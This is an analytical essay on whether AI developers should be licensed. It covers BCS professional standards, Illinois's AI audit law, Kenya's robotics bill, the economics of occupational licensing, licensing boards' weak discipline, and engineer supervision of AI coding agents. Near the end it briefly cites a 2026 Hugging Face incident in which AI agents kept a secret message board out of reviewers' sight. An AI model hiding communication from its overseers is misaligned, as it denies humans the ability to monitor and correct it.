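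The British Computer Society (BCS), Britain's chartered institute for IT, is pressing for professional standards. O'Sullivan reports that its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026 that doctors, lawyers and engineers all have responsibilities beyond technical ability. Logan did not call for a compulsory licence. The BCS is leading a government-backed consortium on AI assurance, which Logan described as an emerging profession. AI assurance means checking whether an AI system is safe and does what its supplier claims. In a BCS survey, four out of five members said they wanted recognised ethics training or certification. BCS members have chosen to join a professional body, so other developers may be less keen.

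Voluntary certification needs no new law. A hospital could refuse to buy a triage model unless a certified engineer had approved it, and if enough hospitals did so, the certificate would become hard to do without. But developers without one could still sell to customers who didn't require it.

Illinois has chosen to require audits of AI companies rather than regulate their engineers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the act, which is the first state law of its kind. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the audit requirement begins in January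 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most makers of triage software would be too small to need an audit, and the act gives injured patients no right to sue.

The auditors' qualifications became an issue early. In a committee hearing in May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who may conduct an audit and what it should include. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Curran was evidently satisfied, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists him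 as a co-sponsor a week later. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

A column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complained that Illinois's law requiring audits of AI developers "describes a profession that does not exist". Developers have until 2028 to find auditors, and demand may come from other states too. California's governor had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

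Auditors may be more practical to license than AI engineers. There would be far fewer of them, they would work for outside clients as civil engineers do, and the law already reserves a task for them. But they would need some agreement on what makes a model safe before they could judge much more than paperwork, and licensing them would not provide that agreement.

### Kenya's bill

At least one national parliament has received a proposal to regulate AI practitioners as a profession. DataGuidance's *Kenya* reported that in November 2023 the speaker of Kenya's National Assembly announced a petition from the Robotics Society of Kenya, a private group, asking Parliament to enact a bill the society had drafted. The bill would create an official Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society. Kiprono (2024), in *Kenya's AI regulatory model must consider global trends, human rights*, compares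 this body to the Law Society of Kenya, which oversees the country's lawyers.

Reports conflict on whether the bill would require anyone to have a licence. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) quoted a clause allowing the new society to grant licences and reported that unlicensed robotics and AI businesses could face a fine of up to a million shillings, two years in prison, or both. Techpoint Africa replied that the bill contained no such fine or prison term.

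They may have been reading different drafts. One version of *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* refers to legislation from 2025, so someone must have revised it after the petition. Its list of clauses includes nothing on licences. The society would enforce a code of conduct for its members, but any Kenyan could join for free, without an exam. It would also fund school chess clubs and promote a universal basic income. The draft describes a body closer to a government-funded membership society than to a licensing board.

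Kenyan IT professionals and their organisations opposed the bill, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* describes it as a draft that has made no progress. Kenya's Senate is now considering a separate bill, which had its first reading in April 2026 and would create an AI commissioner, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The commissioner would register and audit AI systems, according to HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), so the bill focuses more on the technology than on the people who build it.

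## Would licensing make AI practitioners' work safer?

The best argument for licensing the people who build AI, rather than only regulating their employers, is that a licence could help them refuse unsafe work. Today, an engineer who objects to a product can complain or quit, but the company can usually find someone else to finish it.

### Refusing to build it

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, give the example of developers who realise that their company's hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the tool might make it perform worse. When the developers report the problem, their managers may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example draws on conversations at conferences, where developers who thought their work was unethical asked the researchers whether to risk their jobs over it.

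Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would be best off if every developer refused, but refusing harms each of them so much that they comply. A developer who refuses alone also achieves little, because the replacement builds the same tool. Companies face a similar problem because a firm that holds back may lose business to less careful competitors.

They propose a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, with a single code for the whole profession. A company would gain little by firing a developer who refused to break the code, because any replacement would have to follow the same code and could lose the same licence. If no company could find people to do such work, the companies' dilemma would disappear too.

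Sharma reaches a similar conclusion from malpractice law. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. In an interview with Fordham, she said an AI engineer who could face a malpractice suit might likewise tell an employer, "I can't do that thing you want me to do." She also imagines the whole profession declining to build facial recognition for the police because the science is not accurate enough.

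All of this depends on how many engineers would refuse. Suppose a company needs one licensed engineer's signature to release a model and employs five people who could give it. Each decides independently and refuses with probability *r*. The company fails only if all five refuse, so its chance of getting a signature is 1 − *r*⁵. That chance is 97% if each engineer refuses half the time and 23% if each refuses 95% of the time.

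A code that persuades half the profession would therefore achieve almost nothing. A larger company would also be more likely to get a signature. If it had 100 qualified engineers and each refused 95% of the time, it would get one more than 99% of the time. To reduce that chance to 23%, each engineer would have to refuse about 99.7% of the time. Under an industrial exemption, the company would not need a signature.

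Real engineers do not decide independently, which strengthens the case for a code, because people who read the same clear rule will tend to refuse the same things. If the five engineers always agreed and refused 95% of the time, the company would get its signature only 5% of the time. A rule against releasing a model that has not passed a particular test would probably work better here than a general duty to protect the public, which each engineer will interpret differently. A law could also require the company to disclose any earlier refusals to each engineer it asks to sign.

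The refusal argument applies only to dangers that engineers recognise. It applies to the Volkswagen engineers but not to the Hyatt engineers, who had not checked the connection they approved. Strümke and colleagues accept that codes may have less effect than they expect, and that governments will also have to regulate the companies.

### Hiring abroad

A company that cannot get a signature at home might look for one in another country. Surgeons usually have to be where their patients are, but developers can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Strümke and colleagues admire medicine's ethical codes partly because the codes do not depend on any one country's legislation, but a shared code would not stop a company from moving the work to a country where nobody enforces it.

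Engineering licensing suggests a better solution, since a building in Missouri needs an engineer licensed in Missouri, wherever the drawings come from. A country could similarly require one of its own licensed engineers to approve any high-risk AI system sold there. That engineer would need enough access to the foreign team's work to judge it, or the approval would be a formality. The rule would not cover systems that a company uses only internally in another country, which can still do harm elsewhere, as in the Hugging Face incident.

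### What medicine already had

Strümke and colleagues take medicine as their template, and Sharma borrows its oath. Mittelstadt had already explained why the comparison is difficult in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). At least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, which had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. But medicine could apply its principles because it had several things AI development lacked.

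Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and the law reinforces this by making the doctor a fiduciary. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Those in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders, while users and the people affected by a system may want quite different things. This situation has changed little since 2019. Engineering codes create a duty to the public even though engineers have no patients, and a licensing law could do the same for AI developers. But it could not make the company's interests match the public's, so a licensed developer would still feel pressure from both sides.

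Medicine also had a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and later scandals forced doctors and researchers to improve their rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and had not been through anything comparable. Licensing would not give them such a history immediately, but a board's decisions would gradually build one. The incidents of 2026 have at least given the field some serious failures to learn from.

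AI practitioners lack proven methods for turning principles into practice, and this is the hardest gap to fill. Everyone can agree that AI should be fair, but people mean conflicting things by fairness, and the developer has to choose among them. Medicine has ethics committees, accredited training and a large stock of past cases to help with such choices. For technology, researchers had tried most of the equivalent methods in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Licensing depends on such methods, because an exam needs material to test and a board needs a standard for judging an engineer's conduct. Developers now have more procedures, including those that Illinois requires, but that doesn't mean they know the procedures work.

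The last difference was accountability, where a licence would help most directly because it would add the penalty that computing's own codes lack. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the existence of a code alone had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. This is consistent with the McNamara experiment, in which reading the ACM's code made no significant difference. These findings give good reason to expect more from a code with penalties.

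Since 2019, lawmakers have done more to hold AI companies accountable than to hold individual developers accountable. Mittelstadt wanted both held accountable. He suggested that licensing start with developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, but warned that focusing on unethical individuals distracts from unethical businesses.

### What licensing has done in other occupations

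Economists have studied the effects of licensing on pay and employment much more than on safety. The most relevant study, *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018), scored each state's rules for engineers on factors such as education, experience and exams, and compared the scores with census survey data on civil, electrical and industrial engineers from 2001 to 2012. After adjusting for workers' characteristics and lasting differences between states, it found that the strictest rules were associated with 0.7% higher wages and 0.9% longer hours, but neither difference was statistically significant.

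Some of their estimates linked a professional exam requirement to wages about 10% lower across the three groups. Only Ohio and Arkansas changed that requirement during the period, so this result is fragile. The survey also did not show which engineers held a licence, so combining them with unlicensed engineers could hide an effect on licence holders.

The small effects make sense, because most engineers can work without a licence. According to the study, 31% of civil engineers and 9% of electrical engineers had one in 2012. A similar licence for AI practitioners would probably cost AI companies little, but it would be unlikely to make AI much safer if most practitioners could ignore it. The study did not measure whether engineering was safer in states with stricter licensing.

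*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) found much larger effects in occupations that only some states license, such as electricians, opticians and dental assistants. Kleiner and Soltas used a national survey that first included questions about licences in 2015. For each occupation in each state, they checked whether the share of workers with a licence was unusually high for that occupation and that state.

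Moving from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed workers more, but this offset only 80% of the rise in prices. Workers' higher pay covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%.

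These results might not carry over to AI. Kleiner and Soltas say that their main findings don't cover doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. By extrapolating, they estimated that licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by 50% in universally licensed occupations, enough to make licensing worthwhile, and by nothing in occupations that no state licenses. AI developers are currently unlicensed, like waiters and cashiers. But states leave waiters unlicensed because waiting tables is not very dangerous, whereas AI developers are unlicensed because their field is new.

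A bigger problem is that the model counts only benefits that customers are willing to pay for and assumes that the work harms no one else. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that this could understate the value of licensing in some occupations, and give the example of passers-by at a construction site. Harm to third parties is a large part of the worry about AI. The 12% figure is evidence that licensing can be expensive, but it is not enough to determine whether licensing AI engineers would be worth it.

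Research on the quality of licensed work is less encouraging. The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* reports that most studies found no relationship between licensing and quality or a mixed one. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its summary warrants some caution. The Archbridge Institute, another critic, calls the results "mixed outcomes at best", citing a 2022 collection of international case studies. The Mackinac Center, also a free-market group, quotes a report by the Obama administration, which had no obvious reason to favor such groups. In that report, stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies.

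The individual studies are more informative than the tally. One study listed in the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* linked early midwifery laws to lower maternal mortality. Another found that requiring accountants to have more education had no effect on how quickly they were promoted or how long they stayed at a firm. The *Research* page of CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, describes a study of Uber drivers that found no consistent evidence that those with an occupational licence gave better service or drove more safely. In Houston, drivers who joined after deregulation were indistinguishable from those who had already held a licence.

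The accountants already had degrees, and the Uber drivers presumably had ordinary driving licences. Early midwives may have had much less training before licensing laws. If that explains why the results differed, licensing does the most good where it introduces basic training that people would otherwise lack. AI developers are highly educated, but rarely in safety, so Sharma's compulsory courses could be a real improvement. Three studies are too few to be confident about this.

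### How boards discipline their own

It must also be possible to lose a licence. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has probably studied this more closely than anyone. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examines the membership of all 1,790 American licensing boards. She later spent four years following boards in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people across 28 professions.

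At the first meeting she attended, the board returned a licence to a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. She told Freakonomics Radio that the members spent most of the hearing working out how to require a chaperone without alerting his future patients. In another case, federal authorities arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals for dealing opioids, most of whom had no record of board discipline. The boards could have issued emergency suspensions, but they took no action at meeting after meeting.

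Allensworth does not think the board members were corrupt. They were working professionals who saw something of themselves in the accused and believed in second chances. They understood medicine but had little experience of regulation. Licence fees paid for the investigators, and the members wanted to keep their colleagues' fees low. The boards also relied on complaints from customers, but customers often cannot tell when a professional has served them badly, and some wanted the opioids. In *The Fallen Professional*, Allensworth calls the boards' performance "profoundly disappointing" in the areas where they could be useful.

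Much of this evidence comes from one state and from medicine, and engineering boards may be stricter, as Missouri's was after the Hyatt collapse. But engineers and surveyors dominate those boards, so members could have the same sympathies. An AI board might have a harder time than a medical or engineering board. A person turned down for a job may never learn that a model made the decision, let alone who approved the model. If the board drew its expert members from a few leading companies, they would often be judging former colleagues or competitors.

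Discipline can also move bad practitioners somewhere else. Allensworth found that 80% of doctors working in Louisiana's prisons had a history of major discipline. An AI engineer who lost a licence might move to work that does not require one. Under Sharma's plan, that would include work in research labs and on open-source projects.

### Sharma's replies

Sharma accepts that professions often use licensing to keep competitors out and that boards often enforce their rules badly. But she argues that critics who call licensing protectionist generalise from silly cases such as hair braiding, and that even the harshest of them see a use for it where customers cannot judge the work. She would balance the board's membership, and she notes that a 2015 Supreme Court ruling about North Carolina's dentists already exposed licensing boards to antitrust suits.

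The evidence partly supports her. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing looks better in the occupations where it is most common. But the 29% fall in employment they found is an average across many occupations, so the harm from licensing isn't limited to isolated cases. Antitrust law is also a slow remedy, because somebody has to bring a case after the board has shut people out.

Sharma blames weak enforcement on a lack of money. Medical boards are understaffed, and she wants the government to fund an AI board properly and open its disciplinary process to the public. She also suggests a separate enforcement agency, modeled on accounting, where the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the standards.

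Allensworth's findings support the case for outside funding, since board members have a reason to keep their boards' budgets small. But more money would not have solved the problem in the opioid cases, where the boards knew about the arrests and still waited. A separate enforcer is the more convincing reply, because it takes the decision away from the accused person's peers. Britain does something similar with doctors, whose cases go to a tribunal that operates separately from their regulator. Adding engineers who no longer practise would help less, as they may feel much the same loyalty.

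Separate enforcement creates a problem for Sharma's argument, which rests partly on officials' lack of expertise, because officials would need some of that expertise to decide disciplinary cases. Having the profession write the standards and an agency enforce them seems a reasonable compromise, provided the standards are specific enough for an outsider to apply.

### When AI writes the code

The case for licensing developers took shape when people wrote nearly all software. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, which weakens the refusal argument. Developers who objected to a project could once delay it by refusing to work on it, but a company with enough AI agents can carry on without them. Refusal then matters only if the law requires a person's signature. The company might also employ fewer people who can sign, which would make their refusals more likely to stop a project.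 In the earlier illustration, where each engineer refuses half the time, cutting the number of engineers from five to two reduces the company's chance of getting a signature from 97% to 75%.

The signature should also mean that an engineer has been in responsible charge, personally supervising the work. If an engineer directs 30 agents that each write 1,000 lines of code a day, reading one day's output at 300 lines an hour would take 100 hours. Responsible charge over agents therefore cannot mean reading everything they write.

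It could mean deciding what the agents may do and which systems they can reach, setting the tests their work must pass, and personally approving any change that could cause serious harm. The engineer would also have to watch how the agents behave. In the Hugging Face incident that O'Sullivan reported in 2026, someone who reviewed only the code the agents submitted might have missed their secret message board.

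Engineers will be tempted to have other AI systems do the checking, which is sensible as a first pass. But the Hyatt engineers could not excuse themselves by blaming the fabricator. By the same reasoning, an engineer who approved a model would be responsible for code that only another AI had reviewed. Unless the law also limited how much work one person could approve, companies might pay someone to take the blame. Companies would fight such a limit because it would slow them down considerably.

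Replacing junior staff with AI agents also removes people who might object, like the technician who questioned the change to the Hyatt walkways. A better supervisor could have acted on that question and saved the hotel's guests.

Junior engineers also need the work to learn. PE candidates usually need four years of experience. An AI engineer who completed four years in December 2026 would have started just after ChatGPT's release in autumn 2022, and would have spent much of that time learning tasks that agents now do. Someone starting today may direct agents from the first week and never learn to spot the agents' mistakes.

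One way round this is to copy hospitals, which let junior doctors treat patients under supervision even when a senior doctor would be quicker. AI companies could create similar posts, in which juniors build some components themselves, review agents' work alongside an experienced engineer and investigate failures. This would be slower and more expensive than leaving the work to agents, so most companies would probably not do it unless a licensing law made them. Without such posts, fewer engineers would qualify each year under a requirement for supervised experience, and a shrinking group of older engineers would have to sign for more and more code.
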